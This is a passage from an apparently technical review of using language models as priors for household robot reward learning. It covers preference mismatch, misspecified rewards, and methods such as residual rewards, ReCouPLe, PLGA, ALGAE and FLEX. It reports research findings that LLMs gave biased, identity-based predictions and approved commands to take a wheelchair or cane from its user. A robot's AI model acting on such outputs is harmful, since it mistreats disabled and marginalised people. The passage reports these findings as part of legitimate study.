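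Disagreement among people accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's 41% and perfect agreement. A robot that always gave the most popular human answer to each question would have matched 49.1% of first choices, and no robot that gives everyone the same answer could have done better on these data. About 51 of the 59 missing points therefore come from differences between people, and only 8 from failing to pick the popular answer. A better model of people in general could recover only those 8. Recovering the rest requires information about the individual, which is the point of the distinction that Peng, Bobu and colleagues draw between general and personal preferences.

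The personality descriptions also failed to reproduce the variety of human answers. With equal numbers of responses, people chose an average of 4.68 different behaviours per situation, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. Agreement among six or all seven models can therefore be a poor indicator of how widely people's wishes vary. A designer who turned the models' votes into prior probabilities would give too little weight to unusual wishes, and people with those wishes would have to provide more demonstrations before the robot learned what they wanted.

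These answers are an imperfect record of intent. Each participant answered one question twice, and only 43 of the 99 usable pairs had the same first choice both times. Some of the inconsistency may be inattention, but one repeated question per person can't distinguish that from indifference between two good options. The questionnaire was in Chinese and entirely in text, and all the researchers work for a robotics company. The exact percentages may not hold in other homes, but the gap between what people accept and what they prefer is large enough that it probably will.

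Stating an unusual wish may not be enough to override a model's prior. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use, most of them small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each question gave a household picture, some background and several reasonable actions that served different values. In one, the robot can mop up water in a hallway or comfort a woman who is crying there. Without instructions about which value to put first, the models tended to choose actions that favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines, and neglected privacy. When told to prioritise the value behind their default choice, the models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time, but when the instruction went against the default, the rate fell to between 13% and 25%, about the same as choosing at random.

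Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it chose the right action in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases. Training on such questions helped a great deal, raising one of the 2-billion-parameter models from 18% to 78%. The study has no human answers to compare with, and language models wrote the situations and the value labels, so it can't establish that neglecting privacy conflicts with what any particular household wants. It does show that models of this size may keep to a default despite a clear instruction. Larger models may follow instructions better, and a reward learner could weigh the instruction separately from the model's choice of action.

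### Whose preferences does the model hold?

When a robot has no information about an individual's tastes, its designer may be tempted to tell the language model what kind of person the robot is serving. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such descriptions by giving language models unfinished sentences from a robot's point of view and computing the probability of each possible ending. For instance, a cleaning robot had to predict whether a room would be clean, acceptable or dirty, given only a description of its occupant.

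GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to a dirty room if the occupant had ADHD or was a child, a teenager or "young". Mistral 7B, a small open model, favoured "dirty" only for a Black person. When asked how far away a person would like the robot to stand, GPT-3.5 chose "far" only for an autistic person, and Mistral chose it for Jewish people and atheists. Mistral's output also depended on wording. It associated "Gypsy" with dirty rooms but not "Romani", although both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur.

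The test compares predictions across groups rather than comparing them with what members of those groups want, so it shows unequal treatment more than it measures error. Either would be a problem for reward learning, because the people a prior misjudges have to correct it. If a cleaning robot took the 0.8 as its prior, a tidy person with ADHD would have to provide evidence against it, while a neighbour without that label would start with a favourable prior. A group label can also hide the preference that matters most to someone. Azeem and colleagues mention that some blind people arrange their belongings carefully so that they can find them, and a robot that tidies to a general standard would undo the arrangement.

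The discrimination tests covered only GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both long superseded, although King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), which announced the journal version of the research, describes the result as one about popular models. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on the models that robots would use in 2026, so it is unclear whether the particular biases persist. A match is more likely when people agree on what they want, but agreement doesn't guarantee it. In the same research, the models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user, which hardly anyone would want.

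Examples of a person's behaviour are a better guide to what they want than a label. TidyBot, a tidying robot from 2023, used a language model to turn examples of where one person keeps things into general rules, which it applied to new objects. The language model still has to generalise, but from evidence about that person.

### What matters and how much

The fact that a laptop should be kept dry doesn't determine whether a robot arm should pass 5 or 40 centimetres from it. The evidence that language models can estimate amounts is weaker than the evidence that they can identify what is relevant, and one commonly used score can fail to distinguish between these abilities.

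Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave several language models the questions from three earlier studies of people. In one study, people had rated possible robot responses to an event such as dropping a box, including apologising, explaining itself, saying what it would do next and asking for help. GPT-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's, where 1 means an identical order. In a second study, about how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were, the correlation was 0.83. However, GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people did, especially to the robot announcing what was happening or what it would do next.

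A high rank correlation doesn't rule out a mismatch in the sense used here, because the researchers computed it for one response at a time, across situations. With invented ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Announce next step: people / model | Apologise: people / model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drops a box | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| Robot blocks a doorway | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 |

For each response, the model ranks the two situations in the same order as people do, so the rank correlation is perfect. But in both situations people prefer an apology, while the model rates an announcement higher. Consistently rating one response too high or too low is enough to change what the robot does.

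Later work has not closed this gap. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people described in their own words how fast a robot should move, how much distance it should keep and whether it should take a shorter or longer route. GPT-4o and a Mistral model turned the descriptions into rules and then into numerical preferences. Both models extracted relevant rules and gave acceptable explanations, but no robot acted on the numbers during the user study. A person can hardly judge from an explanation whether the resulting number is right, even though they can easily tell whether a rule such as "keep more distance in narrow corridors" is what they meant.

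Masked IRL also doesn't test whether the language model can judge how much each feature matters, since every weight in its simulated preferences is +1, −1 or 0. The QuickLAP results are more encouraging, but its model also received the current weights and the effect of the push, which gave it a scale to work from. On present evidence, designers are safer taking the relevant features from the language model and letting the person's demonstrations or corrections set the weights.

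### Settings that text covers well or badly

The prior is probably better in settings people write about often, such as spilled coffee, than in those they rarely write about, such as joint angles. No study cited here tested this by varying the amount of relevant text while holding the task fixed, but several failures are consistent with it. In the third study that Wachowiak and colleagues repeated, people judged some behaviours differently depending on whether a human or a robot carried them out, and none of the language models reproduced these differences well. The models may have applied the human standard to both, since far more has been written about how humans should behave than about how robots should.

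GPT-4 also did worse when it received frames from the original videos instead of written descriptions, partly because it described fewer than half of the scenes correctly. That test dates from early 2024, and newer models may well describe scenes more accurately.

Kwon and colleagues met the same difficulty in their experiments with cluttered desks. A robot can learn from general text that people don't want a finished model car taken apart, but it can't learn from that text whether the half-hidden car on a particular desk is such a model or a toddler's toy. Their robot therefore generated questions about each object and took close-up photographs to answer them. This raised accuracy by an average of 27.7% over a version that used only the initial description.

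The prompts in Masked IRL show that a language model can need detailed help to apply a familiar idea to a robot's reward. Any reader understands "keep the cup upright", but the arm records the cup's tilt as nine numbers in a rotation matrix. Hwang and colleagues had to explain in the prompt which way the gripper's axes point and how each number relates to "up". They also told the models to judge closeness to a person by horizontal distance. Some of the agreement they measured therefore depends on knowledge that engineers supplied for this one arm and table.

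Translating a verbal description into numerical rewards is even harder for walking robots, as the failed canter rewards showed. In other locomotion work, a language model's prior rewarded standing still.

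## How does a wrong prior turn into wrong behaviour, and can data correct it?

GPT-5 picked the right features for a walking robot but combined them badly, which produced that reward for standing still. A language model can also leave out a feature the person cares about, or link the person's preference to the wrong thing in the scene. Each kind of error affects the robot's behaviour differently, and demonstrations correct some much more easily than others.

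### From the model's answer to the arm's path

In the toy handover, the straight path takes 2 seconds, including 1 over the laptop, and the curved path takes 3 seconds and avoids the laptop. Suppose the person's true reward subtracts 1 for each second of movement and 3 for each second over the laptop. The straight path then scores −5 and the curved path −3. The table gives the scores under the true reward and four faulty ones. In the second scene, someone has moved the laptop, so the curved path crosses it for 1 second and the straight path avoids it. The arm always takes the path with the higher score.

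| Reward | First scene: straight / curved | The mug goes | Second scene: straight / curved | The mug goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5 / −3 | clear of the laptop | −2 / −6 | clear of the laptop |
| No laptop feature | −2 / −3 | over it | −2 / −3 | clear of it |
| Laptop penalty of 0.5 | −2.5 / −3 | over it | −2 / −3.5 | clear of it |
| Laptop bonus of 3 | 1 / −3 | over it | −2 / 0 | over it |
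| Penalty on the laptop's old place | −5 / −3 | clear of it | −5 / −3 | over it |

A prior can be wrong because the language model omits a relevant feature. For "hand me the coffee", the model lists the mug and the person but not the laptop, so the laptop's weight stays at zero and the reward depends only on time. The arm therefore takes the shortest path. In the second scene, this path happens to miss the laptop, and an observer might think the robot had avoided it deliberately.

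Demonstrations can make an omission worse. If the person guides the arm along the curve, the learner can only attribute the detour to its remaining features. In the original figures, the curve also brings the mug close to the person, and each demonstration is three times as likely under "stay near the person" as under "take the shortest path". Three demonstrations therefore shift the odds by a factor of 27 towards a false explanation. If the laptop is later next to the person, the arm will move towards the laptop.

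An error in the size of the laptop penalty may have no effect on the robot's motion. Curving around the laptop takes one extra second, so the arm does it for any penalty above 1, and a penalty of 1.5 produces the same motion as the true penalty of 3. Below 1, the arm goes straight over the keyboard. The threshold depends on the scene. If the only way around took four extra seconds, this person would accept a second over the laptop, and a robot with a penalty of 6 would annoy them by taking the detour.

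Giving a feature the wrong sign does more damage than leaving it out. The language model may have confused a feature that measures distance with one that measures closeness, and so proposed a bonus where the person wanted a penalty. A robot without the laptop feature crosses the laptop only when it is in the way, but a robot with the wrong sign detours to reach it. Each extra second over the keyboard adds 3 to the reward and subtracts 1, so if the arm can choose its own speed, the best plan is to hover there. A more capable optimiser will exploit the error more fully.

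The error in the last row of the table is the hardest to notice. The reward penalises the part of the tabletop where the laptop sits in the first scene, so in that scene its scores are identical to the true ones. An engineer who tested the robot only there would find nothing wrong. In the second scene the laptop has moved, and the arm carries coffee over it to avoid an empty patch of tabletop.

### What more demonstrations can do

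The odds calculation shows how much data a wrong prior costs. If each demonstration is k times as likely under the right reward as under the wrong one, the right reward becomes the more probable after n demonstrations, where

n > log(prior odds against the right reward) / log(k)

With a prior of 0.1%, the odds against are 999 to 1. At k = 3, the formula gives 6.3, which rounds up to the seven demonstrations mentioned earlier. The probability is 42% after six demonstrations, 69% after seven and 95% after nine. A prior of one in a million needs only 13, because each demonstration triples the odds. So a language model that assigns a preference a very low prior does limited harm if the demonstrations are informative. With less informative demonstrations, at k = 1.5, the 0.1% prior needs 18.

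No value of k helps if the prior is zero. A hard mask sets the prior to zero, but the soft mask that Hwang and colleagues used does not.

Demonstrations are also weak evidence about the size of the penalty. With the true penalty of 3, the Boltzmann model gives the curve a probability of 88%, and with a penalty of 6 it gives 99%. A demonstration of the curve is only 1.13 times as likely under the larger penalty, so it takes about 20 demonstrations to shift the odds tenfold. The learner would get much better evidence from a scene with a longer detour, where the two penalties make different paths optimal.

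At k = 1 the evidence has no effect, so the prior determines which explanation the robot favours. This happens if the laptop is always beside the person and every demonstration keeps well away from both until the last moment. "Avoid the laptop" and "avoid the person" then predict the same path. If the language model favours "avoid the laptop", the robot behaves well as long as the person was worried about the laptop. But if they dislike hot coffee near their face, the arm will bring the mug in close as soon as someone puts the laptop away.

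*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in which a laptop and a cup stood close together. When the data consisted of corrections to the robot's movement, all the models learned high values around the place where the two objects had been, and none learned that the feature concerned the laptop. When the data came from moving the laptop away, a model called Relational learned something close to the true feature. In a simpler test without this ambiguity, Relational was the only model to learn a consistent feature from both kinds of data. One of the others didn't receive enough information about the scene to do so. Data can therefore correct the error only if the person changes the right thing and the model can represent that change.

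### A prior plus a correction

Demonstrations are not the only data that can repair a reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use comparisons: a person watches two short clips of the robot and chooses the better one. The prior reward stays fixed, and a neural network learns what to add to it:

reward(s, a) = prior(s, a) + correction(s, a, prior(s, a))

Here s is the state and a the robot's action. The probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is the Boltzmann model with two options:

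P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the total reward over a clip, usually 50 steps long. Training adjusts the correction until these probabilities fit the choices, and the robot meanwhile learns to act on the current sum.

The method has a Bayesian reading. If the learner's belief about the reward is a bell curve centred on the prior, the most probable correction maximises

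log P(choices given prior + correction) − correction² / (2σ²)

so a large correction needs strong evidence. In practice Cao and colleagues replace the second term with a limit that keeps the correction between −1 and 1. This has a consequence for badly wrong priors. The correction can change the difference between two steps by at most 2. If the prior scores every step of a bad clip more than 2 above every step of a good one, no number of comparisons will reverse their order, just as with a prior probability of zero. They therefore shrink any prior whose values spread too widely, and put the language model's rewards on a scale from −1 to 1.

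The experiments compared three sources of priors. One was a hand-written rule, such as "keep the gripper near the object and the object near the goal". Another was a reward learned by imitation from 50 demonstrations. The third, the language prior, was a reward program that GPT-5 wrote from the task and the simulator's source code. The researchers sampled five programs, kept the one that ran best, and never revised it. The baseline, PEBBLE, learns its whole reward from comparisons. A scripted teacher with access to the true reward made the comparisons.

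On four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, GPT-5's reward was the strongest of the three. It led to the highest success rate and the fastest learning, and all three priors beat PEBBLE. A further experiment on one of these tasks, pressing a button, tested what happens when the teacher makes mistakes. These are the final success rates:

| Prior | Teacher unsure about close calls | 10% of choices wrong | 15% of choices wrong |
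|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Imitation | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The first column uses a different learning algorithm and a shorter training run than the other two, so only comparisons within a column are fair. GPT-5's reward and the hand-written one performed about equally here. Both made the learner far more tolerant of mistakes, but at a 15% mistake rate the success rate still fell by about half, so a person who answers carelessly can't reliably correct the prior.

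The camera versions of the tasks show that data can repair an omission in the reward. The reward program had no access to the object's current position, so GPT-5 wrote rewards that used only its starting position. Robots trained on these rewards alone almost never succeeded, because they learned to move through the right area without finishing the task. Robots trained with the correction as well solved both tasks. The correction network received the camera image and could learn from it what the program had left out.

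### The reward for standing still

GPT-5's prior did worse on walking tasks from DM-Control, another set of simulations. In one of them, a two-legged walker has to move at 1 metre per second with its torso upright and 1.2 metres high. The true reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score. GPT-5 found the same three quantities, speed, uprightness and height, but added them:

prior = 1.0 × (closeness to 1 m/s) + 0.5 × uprightness + 0.5 × (closeness to 1.2 m)

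The table applies the two formulas to a walker with perfect posture.

| Speed | GPT-5's reward (maximum 2) | True reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| 1 m/s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.14 | 1.00 |

Standing still earns half the maximum reward under GPT-5's formula and a sixth under the true one. The first steps matter most for learning, but going from a standstill to 0.25 m/s adds only about 0.01 to GPT-5's reward, while it more than doubles the true reward. If the walker also leans forward by 26 degrees, it loses 0.025 for posture, so its GPT-5 reward falls overall. A robot that learns through small improvements will therefore learn to stand still instead of walking. GPT-5's formula also penalises walking faster than the target speed, although the task allows it.

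The correction therefore has to cancel part of the prior before it can teach the robot to walk. The robot learned more slowly than it did with a hand-written prior that rewarded only an upright torso. Cao and colleagues base their explanation of the delay on a reading of GPT-5's code, and the arithmetic supports it. In the handover example, the equivalent mistake would be to list the laptop but get the size of its penalty wrong.

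A prior with the wrong sign everywhere was surprisingly easy to correct. When the researchers multiplied the hand-written button-pressing reward by −1, the robot still reached 100% success. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it could learn that lower values were better, and within 50,000 training steps the combined reward ranked nearly all pairs correctly. On a door-unlocking task the robot also recovered, but more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior. A consistently reversed prior is still informative, but one that is right about posture and wrong about speed probably needs a more complicated correction.

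These repairs took a lot of data. The button task used 5,000 comparisons, or about seven hours of work at five seconds each. With smaller budgets, down to about 500, the hand-written and GPT-5 priors still gave at least 85% success, while PEBBLE fell below 60%. A hand-written prior also helped when five volunteers taught a window-opening task with 400 comparisons. The trials on a physical Franka arm used a hand-written prior too, so neither experiment shows that people can correct a language model's reward.

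For some pairs, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower "true" reward because the other looked clumsy. The experimenters defined the simulator's reward to represent the task, but people watching the robot may want something else, so the scripted teacher may not reflect human preferences.

### Giving the reason for a preference

A correction network can itself learn a coincidental pattern. If every good clip keeps the mug away from both the laptop and the person, the network may learn to avoid only the laptop or only the person. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, address this by asking people why they prefer a clip. In their example, a robot should pick up a box large enough for toys. The large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, so a reward for red fits the data perfectly. The robot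 then chooses a small red box over a large blue one.

Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a sentence such as "because the cube is larger" to a comparison. A pretrained language model, T5, turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which gives a direction in an abstract space. A second network places each clip in the same space. ReCouPLe splits the clip's position into the part that lies along the direction of the reason and the part at right angles to it, and the reward splits accordingly:

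reward = reward along the reason + reward from everything else

Training then requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In the strict version, the second part must give both clips the same value. Suppose the first part gives the large red box 3 and the small blue one 1, while the second part, which has learned to depend on colour, gives them 2 and 0. The strict version adds a penalty of (2 − 0)² = 4, and training reduces this penalty by removing colour from the reward. A looser version only requires the first part to differ more between the clips than the second does. The language model supplies the meanings of words, so that "bigger" and "larger" are treated alike, and doesn't have to guess what the person wants.

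In simulated tests with 1,000 comparisons per task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, a reward learned from comparisons alone ranked 54% of the new pairs correctly, and one trained on two tasks together ranked 60%. Strict ReCouPLe reached 82%, about 1.5 times the first figure, which matches the paper's claim of gains "up to 1.5x". The gain was smaller elsewhere, and on one of four tasks ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the baselines.

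The difference was larger with camera images. ReCouPLe ranked 71% of the picking pairs correctly, while the reward learned without reasons managed only 17%. Guessing would get 50%, so that reward had learned to prefer the wrong colour.

Raising the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that lacked ReCouPLe's split, as the odds calculation predicts for k = 1. ReCouPLe improved to 91%, and it still reached 78% in the standard test when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Keeping the reasons in the training data but removing the rule about the second part of the reward lowered average accuracy on the swapped colours from 87% to 73%.

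The claim of doubled policy performance comes from a different test. The researchers trained rewards on three Meta-World tasks and applied them to a fourth, moving an object to a goal, for which they had no comparisons. The best baseline ranked 55% of pairs correctly, and strict ReCouPLe ranked 66% correctly. The rewards were then used to score existing recordings, and robots that learned the task from those recordings succeeded up to twice as often with ReCouPLe. Strict ReCouPLe still misranked about a third of the pairs, so the doubled success rate doesn't mean that the reasons transferred the whole preference.

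### When the reason misleads

All of ReCouPLe's reasons came from a script that knew the true reward. In the cube tests, the script always gave the right reason. In the Meta-World tests, it picked one at random, weighted towards the features that most favoured the preferred clip, so it could occasionally name a feature on which that clip was no better. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. Even a true reason can be incomplete. If someone says "because it stayed away from the laptop" but also liked that the mug was upright, the strict version pushes the reward to ignore the mug's tilt in that comparison. The researchers note that this version may penalise legitimate differences, and recommend the looser one when people have many different reasons. A reason can also be too narrow, since someone who mentions the laptop may care just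 as much about staying away from a phone.

Another risk is that the language model misreads the reason. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) measured this in an earlier system of the same kind. A simulated Pepper robot had to reach a star in a corridor with three people in it. Participants compared clips and could explain their choices in their own words. GPT-4 translated each explanation into features from a short list (distance to the goal, distance to people and speed) and gave each feature a positive or negative judgement and a high or low value. Software then found the stretch of the preferred clip where the feature was highest or lowest, and training raised or lowered the reward there. With 20 people and 400 comparisons in each group, the robot's reward settled just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 when people gave no explanations.

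Holk and colleagues checked GPT-4's translations against those of a human labeller. GPT-4 was right about the feature 86% of the time, the judgement 77% and the value 80%. It made the same errors as in the handover: it overlooked features, reversed their sign or got their size wrong. In about 12% of cases it also named a feature the person had not mentioned, which could link the preference to the wrong thing. All three accuracy figures are multiples of 1/35, so the check may have covered as few as 35 items.

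Most of GPT-4's misreadings agreed with the general description of the robot's goal in the prompt. Holk and colleagues find this partly reassuring, since a sensible inference about the task can fill in what a person leaves out. But it is a problem when the person wants something unusual, because the model may replace their explanation with its own assumption. GPT-4 misread speed most often, perhaps because moving fast helps the robot reach its goal, while people are more comfortable when it moves slowly. If someone says they liked how slowly the mug approached, GPT-4 could then record a preference for fast movement. Holk and colleagues suggest telling the model not to draw on the general goal when the aim is to learn one person's preferences, but they did not test this.

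## Can demonstrations show that the language model has left something out?

People may act on a preference that they haven't noticed and so can't describe. If someone keeps steering the robot's arm around an object that the reward doesn't account for, the detours suggest that the reward is missing a feature. Three methods look for this kind of evidence. PLGA compares two demonstrations, and ALGAE compares a demonstration with the path that scores best under the current reward. A method from 2020 measures how irrational the person looks under every reward the robot can represent.

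### Comparing two demonstrations

PLGA stands for preference-conditioned language-guided abstraction. Peng and colleagues built it on LGA, in which a language model picks out the relevant objects from the instruction alone. PLGA takes two demonstrations of the same instruction in different scenes and checks two conditions:

- The movements differ by more than a threshold, set at 0.2.
- LGA's simplified picture is identical for both scenes.

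If both hold, the person behaved differently even though the robot's input was the same. Something outside that input must have influenced the person, and PLGA concludes that it was a hidden preference.

For example, a person might demonstrate "throw away the can" in two scenes. In one, a shirt lies on the floor between the robot and the bin, and the person steers the robot straight over it. In the other, a drill lies there, and the person steers the robot around it. LGA keeps only the can and the bin, so its pictures of the two scenes are identical. A robot that imitates from these pictures receives one input paired with two routes. Under the squared-error training that Peng and colleagues used, its best response is the average of the two routes, which suits neither scene.

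PLGA then gives GPT-4 the instruction, a text description of both scenes and the information that the person's behaviour changed. GPT-4 returns possible preferences with probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose it gives "avoid electronics" 0.8, "avoid heavy objects" 0.1 and "avoid sharp objects" 0.1. PLGA measures how undecided the model is by the entropy of these numbers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Using natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.64 here, which is below PLGA's threshold of 1.0, so PLGA adopts "avoid electronics" without asking the person. GPT-4 then selects the relevant objects again with this preference in the prompt, and the drill now stays in the image. If four explanations had been equally probable, the entropy would have been 1.39 and the robot would have asked the person to state their preference.

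With this threshold, the robot would choose between two equally likely explanations without asking. An even split has an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms, which is below the threshold of 1. With base-2 logarithms, it would fall exactly on the threshold. Low entropy also shows only that GPT-4 rates one of its own candidates as more likely than the others. GPT-4 never receives the movements themselves, so it can't detect that the person kept well away from the drill on the side where the bit sticks out.

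Peng and colleagues tested nine hidden preferences on a simulated tabletop, such as picking up only ripe tomatoes, putting things down only on stable surfaces, and sweeping food around a hot stove. For each preference, a script supplied ten demonstrations with the relevant feature in the scene and ten without. PLGA tended to succeed more often than LGA and than imitation from the full image, but the gain was significant for only four of the nine preferences. If PLGA had no effect, nine tests would produce less than one significant result on average, so some of the improvement is probably real. With five test scenes per policy, the experiment could easily have missed smaller gains.

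The script's movements also made detection easy. A person's two attempts at the same route would differ a little, and a can would rarely appear at exactly the same pixels twice. In a real home, the distance threshold would have to allow for unsteady hands, and the second condition would have to allow for nearly identical pictures.

Most people share the nine preferences tested so far, so Peng and colleagues also recruited 12 people for three tasks that depended on more personal ones: a favourite food, a preferred dish and an object to avoid. GPT-4's entropy was significantly higher on these tasks than on the general ones, and the researchers based the threshold of 1.0 on this comparison. Participants typed their preferences, and policies that used their answers did significantly better than LGA on all three tasks, judged against lists of relevant features that the same people had written.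 Participants also found stating a preference much less frustrating than editing such a list. The study shows that asking people helps, but because they did not guide a robot, it does not show that PLGA can infer unstated preferences from their movements.

In the trials with Spot, the demonstrations came from a human operator, who steered the robot around a drill and straight across a shirt. Spot later avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in the demonstrations, and walked across a pair of trousers. It treated the laptop like the drill because GPT-4 had described the preference in words that cover both. Peng and colleagues report that Spot completed its tasks consistently, but they give no success counts. They attribute most failures to poor descriptions of the objects.

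### Comparing a demonstration with the robot's best path

PLGA trains a policy by imitation, and its designers name rewards as a natural next step. Peng and colleagues took that step with ALGAE (Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations). It starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats a loop:

1. Fit the feature weights to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
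2. Compute the path with the highest reward under those weights.
3. Compare this path with one of the demonstrations. If they are close enough, stop.
4. Otherwise give GPT-4o both paths and a description of the scene, and ask for one feature that explains what the demonstration did better. Then have it write code that computes the feature.
5. Add the feature to the list and return to step 1.

In the handover, the first reward depends only on the distance to the goal, so its best path runs straight over the laptop, while the demonstrated path bends around it. ALGAE gives GPT-4o both paths as tables of numbers, and GPT-4o might propose the horizontal distance between the hand and the laptop as a new feature. ALGAE then uses the demonstration to refit the weights. The new feature gets a positive weight, the new best path bends as the person's did, and the loop ends.

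Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated JACO arm carrying coffee. The scores in the table run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. Each cell gives the score for tests with a new goal, then the score for tests in which the relevant object had moved.

| Hidden preference | ALGAE | Language model writes the whole reward | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
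| Keep the cup near the table | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Keep away from the person | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

ALGAE recovered the laptop preference almost completely. For distance from the person, it did no better than a language model that wrote the reward without seeing any demonstrations, although the paper says ALGAE outperforms the alternatives on every feature. Some of the other gaps are also uncertain, because the standard errors reach 0.17 with three random seeds. In simple grid worlds, where the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava, or visit water, ALGAE scored at least 0.99. When two features were missing, its score rose as the loop added them one at a time.

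The arm's prompt made the task easier by describing the cup as fragile and likely to slip, and by listing only the person, the laptop and the table as objects. Spot's surroundings were more cluttered, with a watering can, a plant pot, an apple, a towel and a textbook. ALGAE's lead over the language model alone was larger there than in simulation. Without a demonstration to explain, the model wrote rewards that depended on the robot's position relative to every object.

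Step 3 is a more serious problem for using ALGAE as a check. In the simulations, this step measured how the two paths differed in the *true* features, which the experimenters had used to define the preference, so the loop relied on outside information about whether anything was still missing. The experiments show that GPT-4o can often name a missing feature when there certainly is one, but not that a robot can discover the omission, since a real user's robot has no access to the true features. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is doing the right thing.

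A robot without this knowledge could compare the paths using the features it already has, but a good fit may hide the fact that one is missing. Suppose the only feature is duration, and the person always demonstrates the 3-second curve instead of the 2-second straight path. IRL then gives duration a positive weight, as if the person liked slow deliveries. This makes the curve the best path, which matches the demonstration, so the loop stops.

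Comparing raw positions wouldn't depend on the feature list, but it would pick up every wobble of the person's hand. Each wobble could lead to a new feature, because the prompt requires GPT-4o to name one even if nothing is missing. The prompt also requests a confidence between 0 and 1, but the published procedure doesn't use it.

In FLEX, the method from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a person detects mismatches by watching the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then decides whether to add a feature, broaden an existing one (for example, from laptops to all electronics) or remove an irrelevant one. The paper justifies this design by arguing that demonstrations contain little information about which features matter.

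A comparison of FLEX with ALGAE in grid worlds shows the limits of adding features. ALGAE scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only fault. In six other scenarios, with features that were too narrow or irrelevant, it scored between 0.59 and 0.95, while FLEX never fell below 0.91. Over a series of five corrections on a simulated arm, ALGAE also accumulated irrelevant features and its score declined. Twelve users rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent, but the experimenters had assigned the preferences and showed participants the ideal path beside the robot's, so participants didn't have to notice a fault unaided. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense to interpret each correction, which, according to the paper, fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

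### When the person looks irrational

The third method needs neither a language model nor the true features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a number β to the Boltzmann model:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × R(trajectory)) / Z

The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always chooses the best trajectory when β is very large. Most reward learners fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights. They keep the length of the weight vector constant because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. If the person looks nearly random under every reward the robot can represent, they are probably following a reward that it can't represent. The robot therefore raises an alarm when the most probable β is below a threshold for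 every set of weights.

In the toy handover, suppose the robot has only one reward, which subtracts 1 for each second of movement. The 3-second curve then has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(β)). This is highest, at ½, when β = 0, so after a curved demonstration the robot estimates β as zero and raises the alarm. If the robot also has a reward that subtracts 1 for each second over the laptop, the curve's probability under that reward is 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which reaches 95% at β = 3. A high β now fits the demonstration, so the robot raises no alarm.

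Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a JACO arm as it carried coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward model had three features: efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. When people had to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Distance from the person's body was not a feature, and when people had to keep the cup away from themselves, confidence was low under every reward, both for a single demonstration and for all 12 together.

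When the starting position changed, people again kept the cup away from their body, but some of their paths now also stayed clear of the laptop. From such a path, the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop, which is the mistake from the earlier handover example with the roles reversed. When other participants kept the cup away from their body but ignored the laptop, the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence stayed fairly low, though "avoid the laptop" was slightly ahead.

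False alarms are also possible. The robot did have a feature for the cup's height above the table, and the best path for that feature lowers the cup to the tabletop at once and slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot's model treated as poor behaviour. A single demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the right reward. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. Bobu and Peng add another possible cause, a feature that the robot has but has learned badly. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that the language model left something out.

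The same idea applies when a person pushes a moving arm. For each push u, the estimate of β is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

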